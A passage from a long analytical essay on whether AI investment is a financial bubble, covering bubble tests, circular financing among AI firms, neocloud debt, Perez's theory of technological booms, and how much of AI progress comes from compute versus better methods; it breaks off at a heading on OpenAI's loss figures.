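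The market falls that autumn were consistent with their warning, but the authors do not claim that this proves them right. They count 45 falls of at least 10% in the S&P 500 index of large American companies since 1929, 29 of which did not coincide with a recession. They add that the 1987 fall looked worse than the current one after the same number of trading days, but the market recovered fairly quickly. In the dot-com crash, shares were almost back at their peak after 125 trading days, but then fell for more than two years.

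Companies can overspend even when every executive has a realistic view of the technology. In Rungcharoenkitkul's *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, firms compete in a market where a few winners take most of the rewards. A textbook contest illustrates the problem. Suppose several firms compete for a prize worth $100 billion, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. With *n* firms, each does best by spending

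$100 billion × (*n* − 1) / *n*²

Two firms competing for a prize will spend $25 billion each, or $50 billion in total, while five firms competing for the same prize will spend $16 billion each, or $80 billion in total. In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, the spending also advances the technology, so it is not all wasted, but firms still invest beyond the point where society gains. He writes that a larger boom is "both more likely to disappoint and more damaging when it does", as quoted in The Business Times' *AI investment race could turn debt-fuelled boom to bust*.

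### How economists test for a bubble

The most direct test compares an asset's price with the cash it will produce. If a share will pay a dividend *D* next year, the dividend will grow at a rate *g* forever and investors require a yearly return *r*, the share is worth

*P* = *D* / (*r* − *g*)

A share that pays a $1 dividend next year is worth $25 if investors require an 8% annual return and the dividend grows by 4% a year. If the dividend grows by 6%, the share is worth $50, so in this case a difference of two percentage points in expected long-term growth doubles the price. Anyone who uses this formula to argue that AI shares are overpriced also has to defend a forecast of AI profits.

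Economists can avoid relying on forecasts by comparing share prices with past earnings. The Shiller price-earnings ratio divides the level of the S&P 500 by the companies' average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years. Storm reports that the ratio passed 40 in November 2025, close to its dot-com peak of 44.19, and that share prices fell by 20% to 89% after the five earlier periods when it was above 30. Five periods are a small sample, and the ratio is a poor guide to when prices will fall, since it had already passed 30 in December 2023.

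Other economists look for explosive prices. Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu developed a test that estimates how strongly each period's price, usually measured relative to dividends, depends on the previous one. In the simplest version, the price is *y*ₜ = *ρy*ₜ₋₁ + a random shock, and a value of *ρ* clearly above 1 means that each rise tends to lead to a larger one. But prices can also briefly rise in this way when investors receive a run of good news about future profits.

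In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) looked at what happened after every large price rise in a long record. Their main sample covers 48 American industries from 1926 to 2014. They counted a run-up when an industry's shares at least doubled in two years, beat the market by at least 100 percentage points over the same period, and rose by at least 50% over five years. The five-year condition excludes most recoveries from an earlier slump. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% from any point in the two years after the run-up first met these conditions. They repeated the analysis for sectors in other countries from 1985 to 2014, and also tested different thresholds for the size of the rise.

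| Rise over two years | US run-ups | US run-ups that crashed | Foreign run-ups | Foreign run-ups that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |
| Any two-year period | – | 14% | – | 24% |

In the United States, a crash was nearly four times as likely as usual after a rise of 100%. Of the 15 industries that rose 150%, 12 crashed. These cases were not independent, since the list counts the late-1990s technology boom separately for software, computer hardware, electronic equipment and measuring equipment.

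A high crash rate does not prove that the shares were overpriced. Suppose a share costs $100 and has an even chance of rising to $160 or falling to $50. It crashes half the time, but buyers earn 5% on average. Similarly, after industries in the study rose 100%, some crashed and others kept climbing, and their average return over the next two years matched the market's. Even a correct warning could be expensive to act on. The study's rule picked out software shares in March 1999, and they rose another 59% over the next 11 months before crashing.

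Eugene Fama, a Nobel laureate known for the theory that market prices reflect available information, objects to most talk of bubbles. He defines a bubble as an irrational price rise that implies a predictable strong decline. By that definition, anyone who claims to see a bubble should have a systematic way to predict its end, and Fama said in 2016 that nobody had found such a method. People mostly remember the booms that burst, but others lasted. American health-care shares, for example, doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then rose by more than 65% a year for three more years.

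Greenwood and his co-authors accept Fama's point about average returns but reject his wider conclusion. They found that run-ups were more likely to end badly when volatility had increased, companies had issued many new shares, prices had accelerated or newer firms had risen most. At least five such features still predicted returns after the researchers corrected for having tested many. These signs help identify risky booms but can't be used to date the peak, so Fama's challenge still stands on timing. Bernstein and his co-author cite a 43% fall in semiconductor shares in 2026, after they had doubled. The fall meets Greenwood's definition of a crash, but it doesn't show that the earlier buyers were irrational.

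### Suppliers that finance their customers

The AI industry may be funding part of the demand for its own chips and computing. *Egymásnak adják a milliárdokat az AI-óriások* (Világgazdaság, 2026) gives figures for one example of this circular financing, a deal between Amazon and OpenAI.

In February 2026 Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion and paying the rest only if OpenAI met certain conditions. In the same agreement, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business. Amazon gives OpenAI cash and receives shares, which it records as an asset. OpenAI then pays Amazon for computing, and Amazon records these payments as revenue. Spread evenly, the additional purchases would come to $12.5 billion a year, so Amazon's first instalment would cover a little over a year of them. The full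 investment would cover half of the $100 billion, and OpenAI would have to get the rest from its customers or other investors.

Nobody can trace the particular dollars, because OpenAI has other income and other bills. The deal still makes Amazon's sales harder to interpret. If OpenAI does badly, Amazon's shares in OpenAI lose value and Amazon's cloud business loses a large customer.

BIS economists measured these links among 1,246 AI companies from 2021 to 2025 in a bulletin published in October 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *The interlinked AI business empire and its economics*, other AI companies supplied 55.2% of the investment these firms received, by value. AI companies sent 28.7% of their investment to other AI companies. Deals in which the investor and recipient also traded with each other made up only about 16% of the deals within the industry, but 46.4% of their value.

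Boursorama's *L'IA se finance à 55% en circuit fermé* also reports the bulletin's finding that in 64% of these circular relationships, the investor sold products to the company it invested in. Among companies that provide computing and infrastructure, 15.2% of relationships between suppliers and customers also involved financing, compared with 3.3% in a broad sample of American companies.

The economists counted a whole funding round as circular even if the trading partner supplied only part of it, so the 46.4% is not the share of money that went round in a circle. If a chipmaker puts $1 billion into a $10 billion round, the full $10 billion counts. "AI company" is also a broad term. *The geography of AI firms* (Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) describes a database with the same number of companies, which range from chip designers and cloud providers to makers of AI applications. A cloud provider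 may invest money it earned from advertising or retail, and that money is new to AI even if it comes from an "AI company".

Announced totals can mislead. In September 2025 Nvidia said it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. A year later, according to Liu and Mishra's *Who's paying whom?*, its planned investment was $30 billion, plus a guarantee of up to $105 billion for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio. Nvidia pays nothing on a guarantee unless someone else fails to pay, but then it could owe a great deal. A total that adds guarantees to investments and long-term orders is therefore a poor measure of how much cash has changed hands.

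### Debt and the neoclouds

Losses spread faster when companies have borrowed. Suppose a company buys a data centre for $10 billion, using $8 billion of debt and $2 billion from shareholders. If the data centre's value falls by 20%, the lenders are still owed $8 billion and the shareholders have nothing left. Without debt, the same fall would cost the shareholders a fifth of their money.

Neoclouds are especially exposed because they borrow to buy chips and rent them out, often to a few large customers. Microsoft was the biggest customer of CoreWeave, one of the best-known neoclouds, when Storm wrote. If a customer like that buys less, the neocloud loses income but still owes the same interest. The chips also lose value as new models appear, and Storm expects them to be economically obsolete within two or three years. A company that repays a five-year loan in equal parts would still owe 40%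 of it after three years, possibly on chips that few customers want.

Nvidia's support for CoreWeave shows how these debts can connect to circular financing. Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave, sells it chips and has agreed to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others, under a $6.3 billion contract that runs until 2032. This support makes lending to CoreWeave safer, but weak demand would hurt Nvidia as a shareholder and a supplier while also requiring it to buy the unsold capacity.

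By 5 November 2026 CoreWeave's shares had fallen 70% from their peak in May. James Mackintosh of the Wall Street Journal calls neoclouds such as CoreWeave the "subprime borrowers of this cycle", and Bernstein and his co-author suggest that their fall may set off a wider one. Mackintosh also considers a milder explanation, that a small bubble in data centres and chips has burst while companies such as Amazon and Google, which don't depend on AI for most of their income, remain sound.

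Even rich companies have moved some of their AI debt into separate entities. Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a joint venture to build a data centre in Louisiana. Blue Owl put in about $3 billion for an 80% stake, and the venture sold $27 billion of bonds. The venture owes that money, so Meta's own accounts show less debt. Storm says such ventures can pay two or three percentage points more in interest than ordinary high-grade borrowers, and he thinks problems would still reach the parent companies. According to Quartz (2026), the BIS is also concerned that borrowers in poorly disclosed deals might pledge the same asset to more than one lender.

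### The case against calling it a bubble

Suppliers in many industries finance their customers. Carmakers lend money to car buyers, and people don't take this as a sign that the demand for cars is false. A chip supplier can also see how quickly a customer uses its products, so it may judge the risk better than a bank would. But this financing becomes a problem if the customer has no buyers of its own. In the telecoms boom of the 1990s, the equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent money to network operators, many of which never found enough paying users.

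Anthropic has paying users. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was larger than both investments combined. Some of that revenue may come from other AI companies, whose own funding could run out, but Anthropic no longer relies only on investors to pay its suppliers.

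UBS argued in *Should recent AI financing deals be a cause for concern?* that the circular deals were significant but not overwhelming. It estimated that Nvidia's arrangement with OpenAI would provide up to 13% of Nvidia's projected 2026 revenue. However, UBS looked at only one customer, and Nvidia has invested in several others.

Valuations in late 2025 also looked less extreme than in 2000, with price-earnings multiples rising but still well below their dot-com peaks. The analyst Azeem Azhar tracks five gauges: strain on the economy, strain on the industry, revenue growth, share valuations and the quality of funding. He treats three or more red gauges as a bubble. In November 2025 only the industry gauge was red, according to Nolan (2025), in *AI isn't a bubble—but it's showing warning signs*, because AI revenue covered only about a sixth of investment. That reading had changed partly because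 Azhar replaced forecasts with figures for the previous 12 months.

Storm's Shiller ratio was close to its dot-com peak at the same time, partly because it covers the whole S&P 500 and averages earnings over ten years. The averaging makes fast-growing companies look expensive. If a company's profits have grown by 25% a year, their ten-year average is about 45% of the latest figure, so a share priced at 30 times the latest profits would have a ratio of about 67. Ordinary multiples avoid this problem, but they can look reassuringly low when profits are temporarily high, as Nvidia's may be.

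## The view that a real technology is being paid for by an investment boom

On the third view of AI progress, larger inputs make models more capable, and money from an investment boom pays for most of those inputs. Nvidia's customers may be spending money that investors will never get back, but the chips they buy still train better models. People who hold this view accept much of what Pachocki and Amodei say about scaling and much of what Storm says about finance. Unlike either side, they treat the growth of compute as a result of growing budgets. If the money ran out, existing models would work as well as before, but developers could no longer multiply their compute every year.

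Martin, a Financial Times columnist, said in November 2026 that she has no doubt AI works, but that the internet worked too and "it still crashed the markets a quarter of a century ago". She cites a worst case from Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard, in which American shares lose at least 30% and lenders lose up to $200 billion. Jared Bernstein and his co-author group AI with the bubbles in railways, electricity and the internet, which came with lasting economic gains, rather than with unproductive bubbles in tulips and houses. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley said in a March 2026 podcast, quoted on Carlota Perez's website, that real waves of technology attract speculators and charlatans because they are real.

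### Perez's theory of booms and crashes

Gurley took the idea from Perez, an economist whose work many people now apply to AI. In *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble* (2009), she argues that some bubbles are a normal part of how market economies absorb a major technology. She counts five technological revolutions since 1771, built around canals and mechanised industry; steam railways; steel; oil and cars; and computing. Each lasts more than half a century and has two halves.

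In the first half, which Perez calls installation, financiers leave mature industries whose growth has stalled and back new firms. Two or three decades of experiment follow. Many firms fail, but a few succeed so spectacularly that investors soon have more money than projects to spend it on. They begin buying shares to resell rather than for the dividends, until prices collapse. In the second half, deployment, managers with longer time horizons spread the technology through the rest of the economy. She thinks this happens only if governments restrain finance after the crash.

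In her theory, the bubble is useful because new technologies often need a network. A railway network costs a great deal up front, is of limited use until it reaches most of the places people want to go, and takes years to make a profit. A patient investor might refuse to fund it, but a speculator who plans to sell next month doesn't need to care when it will become profitable. In 1847 British railway investment reached 7% of national income and nearly 55% of the country's gross fixed investment. By comparison, the planned 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft is a little over 2% of American annual output.

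Perez also explains why sensible people join a bubble. By the time one forms, engineers know what they can build. Canal companies could promise to connect any two rivers, and they nearly always succeeded. Investors confused this technical certainty with certainty about profits, even though competition was growing. Investors could make the same mistake with scaling laws. OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss, but no comparable formula predicts what customers will pay for a model or how many rivals will sell something just as good.

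The theory is harder to apply to AI than its popularity suggests. *The AI Bubble Question*, by the analyst firm Creative Strategies, includes a scenario in which AI is the start of a sixth revolution, with the crash and the golden age still to come. Perez herself, in *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024), instead describes AI as a late stage of the computing revolution that began with the microprocessor in 1971, because AI depends on the internet and on cheap, powerful processors. She compares it to plastics, which transformed many industries from the 1930s but belonged to the age of oil and mass production.

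On Perez's dates, the computing revolution has already had its great crash, in two parts, in 2000 and 2007–08, so an AI crash would come in the wrong half of her sequence. Yet an August 2025 article quoted on her website reports her saying that crashes marked every earlier cycle and that the present is "no different". She can reconcile the two statements because she believes governments never properly restrained finance after 2000 and so let the speculation continue. But nobody can use a theory with five cases and this much room for exceptions to predict when AI shares will fall, or whether a golden age will follow. Perez herself warns against reading the sequence mechanically. The mechanism she describes is more useful than her timing, and it raises two factual questions about AI: how much of the growth in compute depends on the boom's money, and how much of what the money buys would outlast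 a crash.

### How much of the growth in compute money buys

The compute used in a training run is the number of chips times the speed of each chip times the length of the run. Each one's share of the growth in compute is the logarithm of its yearly growth factor divided by the sum of all three logarithms. Epoch AI estimated these growth factors for the largest models released from 2018 onwards.

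| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of logarithmic growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 27% |

For faster chips, the calculation is

log 1.41 / (log 1.69 + log 1.53 + log 1.41) ≈ 0.27,

so better chips alone supplied about a quarter of the growth. The three factors multiply to 3.65, less than the 4.17 that Epoch AI measured for training compute directly, because it lacked some of the figures for some models. The result also depends on the starting date. With data from 2017 onwards, chip speed grew about 1.6-fold a year.

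Newer estimates give more weight to the number of chips. Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI attributes a factor of about 1.4 of that to longer runs, which leaves about 3.6 for the number and speed of chips together. If chips still became 1.41 times as fast each year, the number of chips per run grew about 2.5-fold a year. More chips would then account for 58% of the growth, and longer runs and faster chips for 21% each.

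Performance per dollar is a better measure than speed of what developers get without spending more, because a faster chip usually costs more. It has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, which accounts for 25% of fivefold annual growth on a logarithmic scale. Two other comparisons give similar results. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months while their hardware cost doubled every year, so spending accounts for three-quarters of the growth and better value for the rest. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025 while its electrical capacity tripled, so more efficient hardware explains only about a fifth of that growth. These estimates all come from Epoch AI's researchers and could share errors, but only a very large error would reverse the conclusion that most of the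 growth came from buying more hardware.

The cost of the largest training runs may also be growing faster than it used to. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that it had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, compared with 3.5-fold in Epoch AI's current estimate. A developer with a flat budget could increase compute only as fast as compute per dollar improved. At 1.49-fold a year, a tenfold increase would take nearly six years, compared with about 17 months at the recent fivefold rate.

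Longer runs might seem to offer a way round the budget, since a developer can get more compute from the chips it already has by leaving them running. But a run that starts later can use better chips and better methods. Suppose a developer must finish by a fixed date, and chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g*. The best length for the run is then 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, which gives

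1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.715 years, or about 8.6 months.

On the current trend, the largest runs will reach this length around May 2027, though the 90% range extends from August 2025 to September 2029. To keep training compute growing at the same rate after that, developers would have to buy more chips or link together more of those they own. Growth in training compute would then depend even more on funding than it does now.

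### What kept Moore's law going

Moore's law is the standard example of a technical trend that carried on for decades whatever happened to share prices. It began in 1965 as a claim about cost, when Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip company Fairchild Semiconductor, pointed out that a certain number of components per chip made each component cheapest. A chip with fewer components split the cost of the chip and its packaging among fewer of them, while adding more meant that defects spoiled too many chips. The cheapest number was then about 50, and Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much.

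Moore had only a few years of data, in which the number of components on a chip had roughly doubled every year. He extended the trend to 1975 and got 65,000 components per chip, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a page on the origins of the law. The industry kept up with that forecast. In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, looked at newer chips and slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years.

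The forecast then became "a self-fulfilling prophecy", in the words of the Computer History Museum's *Semiconductor History*, because companies planned around it. Each new generation of chips needs lenses, light sources, chemicals and testing machines from many suppliers, who have to start work years in advance. A supplier that is ready too early has no customers, and one that is late holds up everyone else. From 1992 the American chip industry published roadmaps that listed what each future generation would need and when, including problems that nobody yet knew how to solve. An international version followed later in the decade. A company that expected its rivals to meet the schedule had a strong reason to meet it too. The forecast was only partly self-fulfilling, though, because organising research around a shared timetable doesn't guarantee that it will succeed.

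Chip research became much harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending at companies that contributed to better chips by the wages of highly skilled workers. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the density of components on chips kept growing at about 35% a year, so output per researcher fell by nearly 7% a year. The exact figures depend on which companies are included, and some of the research improved other things, such as power consumption, but the increase in effort was still very large.

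AI resembles this history in that developers, chipmakers and power companies all plan for training runs to keep growing, and their plans help make that happen. But chip research took 43 years to grow 18-fold, whereas the cost of a frontier training run, growing 3.5-fold a year, does so in about two years and four months. Moore also promised customers the same component for a tenth of the price after five years. At the current rate, a frontier training run will cost about 500 times as much after five years. AI buyers do get a much better product over that time, and the price of a given ability falls. But the chip industry could fund its progress mostly from chip sales, while AI developers have not yet shown that they can fund theirs from AI sales.

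### The chip slump of 2001

The chip industry's finances were never smooth, but the technical trend barely changed during the slump of the early 2000s. Worldwide chip sales fell 32%, from about $204 billion in 2000 to $139 billion in 2001, and did not pass their earlier peak until 2004. Intel launched the Pentium 4 processor in November 2000 with 42 million transistors, the tiny switches that make up most of a modern chip's components. The January 2002 version had 55 million, and the February 2004 version had 125 million. That is a threefold increase in three and a quarter years, or a doubling about every two years, which matches Moore's revised forecast.

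Intel kept to the trend because it kept spending. Its revenue fell by about a fifth in 2001, but it kept its research budget close to $3.8 billion and raised its capital spending to $7.3 billion. A chipmaker that saved money by skipping a generation would have faced the recovery with outdated products. Intel was still profitable and had cash reserves, so it could build the next factory without having to raise money from anxious investors.

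People who expect AI progress to survive a crash can fairly cite this case as evidence that a cyclical industry can produce a smooth technical trend. But transistor density is a property of each chip, so it doesn't depend on how many chips customers buy. Training compute is a total, and most of its growth comes from buying more chips, so a fall in purchases affects it directly.

If 2001 repeated itself and spending on AI chips fell by 32% while performance per dollar rose by 49%, the two changes would almost cancel out (0.68 × 1.49 = 1.01). The amount of new computing power sold would stay flat instead of growing 2.5-fold. The total in use would still rise, because the new chips would add to those already running. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If the industry had added only the same amount in 2026, the stock would have grown by about two-thirds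 that year, so growth would have slowed sharply but continued.

The closer counterpart to transistor density in AI is the performance a developer gets from each chip or each dollar. Chip designers and AI researchers could keep improving that through a slump, as Intel's engineers did, as long as their employers could still pay them.

### What the railway and telecom booms left behind

The case for a productive bubble rests mainly on two booms in which investors lost heavily and other people got the benefit.

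| | British railways, 1840s | American telecoms, around 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Overbuilding | In 1846 Parliament authorised about 4,500 miles of line, more than the whole network then open | In 2001 carriers were using only a few per cent of their long-distance fibre |
| Losses | Railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850 | Telecom companies lost about $2 trillion in market value, and WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt |
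| What survived | About 6,000 miles of working railway by 1850 | Fibre in the ground and under the sea |
| Who used it | Passengers, mines and factories | Internet providers, then video and cloud companies |

The railway companies sold their shares in instalments. A buyer paid a deposit, often a tenth of the price or less, and owed the rest whenever the company asked for it. Many people bought more shares than they could afford, hoping to sell them before the next payment was due. Share prices peaked in 1845, but construction spending did not peak until 1847, because companies went on demanding the money that shareholders had promised. Roughly a third of the lines that Parliament had authorised were never built. Traffic grew quickly on the lines that were built, and the number of passengers more than doubled during the 1850s. Perez notes that some companies without profits had paid dividends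 out of newly raised capital to keep investors interested, so part of the money was not spent on building railways.

Telecom investors were largely right that internet traffic would grow, but they overestimated how fast. In the late 1990s, people in the industry often claimed that traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs estimated from the available data that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow nearly 2,000-fold at the claimed rate but only eightfold at their estimated rate. Eightfold growth in three years would be fast for almost any industry, but it could not fill networks designed for the larger number. Engineers also learned to send many colours of light down the same optical fibre, which multiplied the capacity of cables that were already half empty.

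When the companies failed, new owners bought the networks cheaply. Global Crossing had spent more than $10 billion on a worldwide network, and in 2003 a Singaporean company bought 61.5% of the reorganised business for $250 million. Owners who had paid so little could charge low prices and still make money. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues that the excesses of the dot-com years paid for infrastructure that the internet used for the next two decades. Creative Strategies claims that the surplus fibre of 2001 was in full use by 2010, but this is hard to check because better equipment keeps raising each strand's capacity.

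These stories show that a crash need not waste everything the boom paid for, but not that a bubble was necessary. Belgium planned its main railway lines as a state project from 1834 and had a connected network within about ten years. Britain's competing companies built duplicate routes that a planner would have left out. When a technology succeeds, the losses also seem more worthwhile in hindsight than they did to anyone at the time, including the shareholders of 1845, who did not choose to give Britain a railway network.

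### How long the assets last

A railway line or a fibre cable could still be useful if customers came years after it was built. Cable makers usually design fibre to last at least 25 years, and a company can upgrade it by changing the equipment at each end. If demand took nine years to catch up with the fibre laid by 2001, as Creative Strategies suggests, the cable still had most of its working life left.

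AI chips don't stay useful for that long. Even companies whose accounts assume a longer life than Storm's two or three years add only a few years. As a rough estimate of how fast the chips lose value, suppose a company buys $1 billion of them just before a crash and they sit idle but undamaged. If performance per dollar keeps growing 1.49-fold a year, the same computing power will cost about $450 million after two years, $136 million after five and $28 million after nine. The old chips would be worth less than that, because they use more electricity for each calculation.

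The comparison with fibre therefore depends on how quickly demand recovers. If a slump lasted only a year or two, a buyer who picked up a bankrupt neocloud's chips at a quarter of their original price could make a large profit, and a university or small AI company might get computing it could never have afforded. The chips would be nearly worthless after a slump as long as the one in telecoms. A chip glut also ends sooner than a fibre glut, because the surplus wears out or goes out of date. The surviving companies would then have to buy chips again, and they would need new investors to pay for them.

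A data centre's building, cooling system and, above all, grid connection last much longer than the chips and could serve several generations of them. They are the closest equivalent in AI to railway track and telecom cable, so Perez's argument applies to them fairly well. But they usually make up the smaller part of an AI data centre's cost, so a crash would probably leave behind fewer useful assets for each dollar lost than the railway or telecom crash did.

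Trained models don't wear out, so anyone who bought one from a bankrupt developer could keep running it as long as there were chips to run it on. Models lose value only because better ones replace them, and that now happens fast. GPT-5 set the ECI record in August 2025 and was 24 points behind the leader by November 2026. If a crash slowed the arrival of new models, existing ones would keep their value for longer. The same might not be true of chips, since Intel and its competitors kept improving theirs throughout the 2001 slump.

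## How much of the gain comes from compute, data and better methods

A fall in investment would do less harm if most of AI's progress came from better methods and data than if it came from buying ever more compute. A developer that stopped buying chips would still have every method it had already worked out. Researchers have tried to measure each share, but their estimates vary so widely that they can be used to support almost any view.

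### How researchers estimate efficiency

The most direct method is to choose a fixed level of capability, plot the training compute of each model that reached it against its release date, and measure how fast the required compute falls. Usually only a handful of models qualify, so the results are noisy. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI gives an extreme example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. The difference probably reflects the two companies' different methods rather than a month of progress, since as a trend it would mean that efficiency rises 5¹²-fold, or 244 million-fold, each year.

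Researchers can instead fit one formula to many models. Ho and colleagues did this in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the usual starting point, with more than 200 test results from models of 2012 to 2023. They took the formula that Hoffmann's group had used to predict loss from model size and data, and let both inputs become more effective over time:

*L* = *E* + *A*/(*N*e^(*gt*))^*α* + *B*/(*D*e^(*ht*))^*β*

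Here *t* is the number of years since a starting date, and *g* and *h* are the rates at which better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. Training compute is proportional to *N* times *D*, so compute efficiency grows by a factor of e^(*g* + *h*) a year. If a year of new methods makes each parameter as effective as 1.5 old ones and each token as effective as two, a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute. In the group's central result, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain each year.

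Later estimates are mostly higher. The *Rosetta Stone* paper of December 2025, which introduced the method behind the ECI, gave three different estimates using three statistical methods. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimated about 20-fold a year, while Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimated threefold.

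| Estimate | Central figure, per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| *Rosetta Stone*, main method | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| *Rosetta Stone*, direct comparison of models | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| *Rosetta Stone*, simple regression | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Scher (2025) | 20× | 2× to 200× |

Reasoning models could account for much of the gap between the threefold and tenfold yearly estimates. The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, while the later ones include some of the gain from reasoning models. Another estimate in Epoch AI's collection puts the efficiency gain from early reasoning models at about tenfold on science and mathematics tests. A one-time tenfold gain within a two-year window multiplies the yearly rate over that window by about 3.2, so a steady threefold trend would look like 9.5-fold. Projecting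 that higher rate forward makes sense only if researchers expect another discovery of the same size every two years.

The statistical models also depend on assumptions about the companies. Ho assumed that laboratories were equally good, and Whitfill argued that this could make Ho's estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

Some of the agreement between estimates is weaker than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of the halving time: eight months from Epoch AI, six months implied by a guess from Amodei, and seven and a half months from Hans Gundlach and colleagues. But Gundlach's group inferred its figure from the prices of open models after allowing for cheaper hardware. A developer can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train, so these figures do not all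 describe the same kind of efficiency.

Holding compute fixed avoids several of these problems. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scored much higher on a broad multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI estimates the improvement at two to five times a year, based on comparisons like this one.

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun gives an even cleaner measurement. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on standardised hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements since May 2024 cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold gain. If that took two years, the yearly gain was nearly sixfold. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that each 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, mostly on ideas that failed.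 At that rate, the full gain took about 5,600 hours, or roughly three years of work for one person.

So methods can improve quickly without larger training runs, at least for tiny models. Some of the gain came from using the chips more efficiently rather than from needing fewer calculations, and a method that helps a tiny model may not help one thousands of times larger.

### Splitting the credit between compute and methods

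The standard way to divide the credit is to compare logarithms. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency grows threefold. Effective compute then grows 13.5-fold, and the share due to physical compute is

log 4.5 / (log 4.5 + log 3) = 0.653 / 1.130 ≈ 58%.

Better algorithms and better data share the other 42%. The split changes a great deal with the efficiency estimate.

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute | Share due to compute |
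|---|---|---|
| 2× | 9× | 68% |
| 3× | 13.5× | 58% |
| 6× | 27× | 46% |
| 10× | 45× | 40% |
| 20× | 90× | 33% |
| 50× | 225× | 28% |

Compute's share of the gain therefore ranges from about two-thirds, if efficiency is at the low end of Ho's 80% range (2), to just over a quarter, if it is at the high end (50).

Even an exact efficiency figure would not determine how much of the gain comes from compute and how much from methods if some methods help more at larger scale. Suppose an old and a new method both score 0 at 10²⁰ FLOP, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to the old method's score and 12 to the new one's. At 10²² FLOP they score 20 and 24, and at 10²³ FLOP they score 30 and 36. A developer that moves from the old method at 10²² FLOP to the new method at 10²³ FLOP gains 16 points. If it changes the method first, the method adds 4 points and the compute adds 12. If it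 increases compute first, the compute adds 10 points and the method adds 6. Both splits are correct, but the log formula doesn't show that the split depends on the order.

The same example shows how efficiency can seem to rise without new inventions. To match the new method, the old one would need 2.5 times the compute at 10²² FLOP, 4 times at 10²³ and 6.3 times at 10²⁴. A researcher who measured efficiency at the frontier each year would record steady progress in algorithms, even though the developer made one discovery and then just kept increasing compute.

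Gundlach and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the measured progress came about in this way. In their small experiments, the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with compute. The results imply a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP. Most of that gain came from two changes, the move from LSTMs to transformers and the move from the Kaplan group's balance between model size and text to the Hoffmann group's. The other innovations they examined added little. Their figures work out at 2.23-fold a year at that scale, below almost every other central estimate.

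The argument depends on extrapolating by five orders of magnitude, from the group's experiments, which used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, to 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI points out that the group also left out post-training and took its figure for better data from earlier research. But if the argument is even partly right, a developer with a flat compute budget would lose more than the 58% in the worked example, because some of the efficiency gains would stop too.

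Developers also need compute to find out which methods work. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, has described innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Developers can identify these only by running larger experiments. Small experiments can also make a good method look bad. Reasoning training, for example, might well have looked like a waste of time on a model as weak as GPT-2. OpenAI's 2024 spending reflects this need, with about ten times as much going to research computing as to the final training runs of its released models. Cutting the compute budget would therefore also slow the discovery of methods, unless AI systems that help with research could make up for the lost experiments.

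Some apparent efficiency gains rely on compute that researchers have counted toward another model. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of a language model called BERT and took only 3% as much compute to train. Researchers who count only the small model's training run will record an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold, but DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT, which Google had to train first.

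### OpenAI's loss figures

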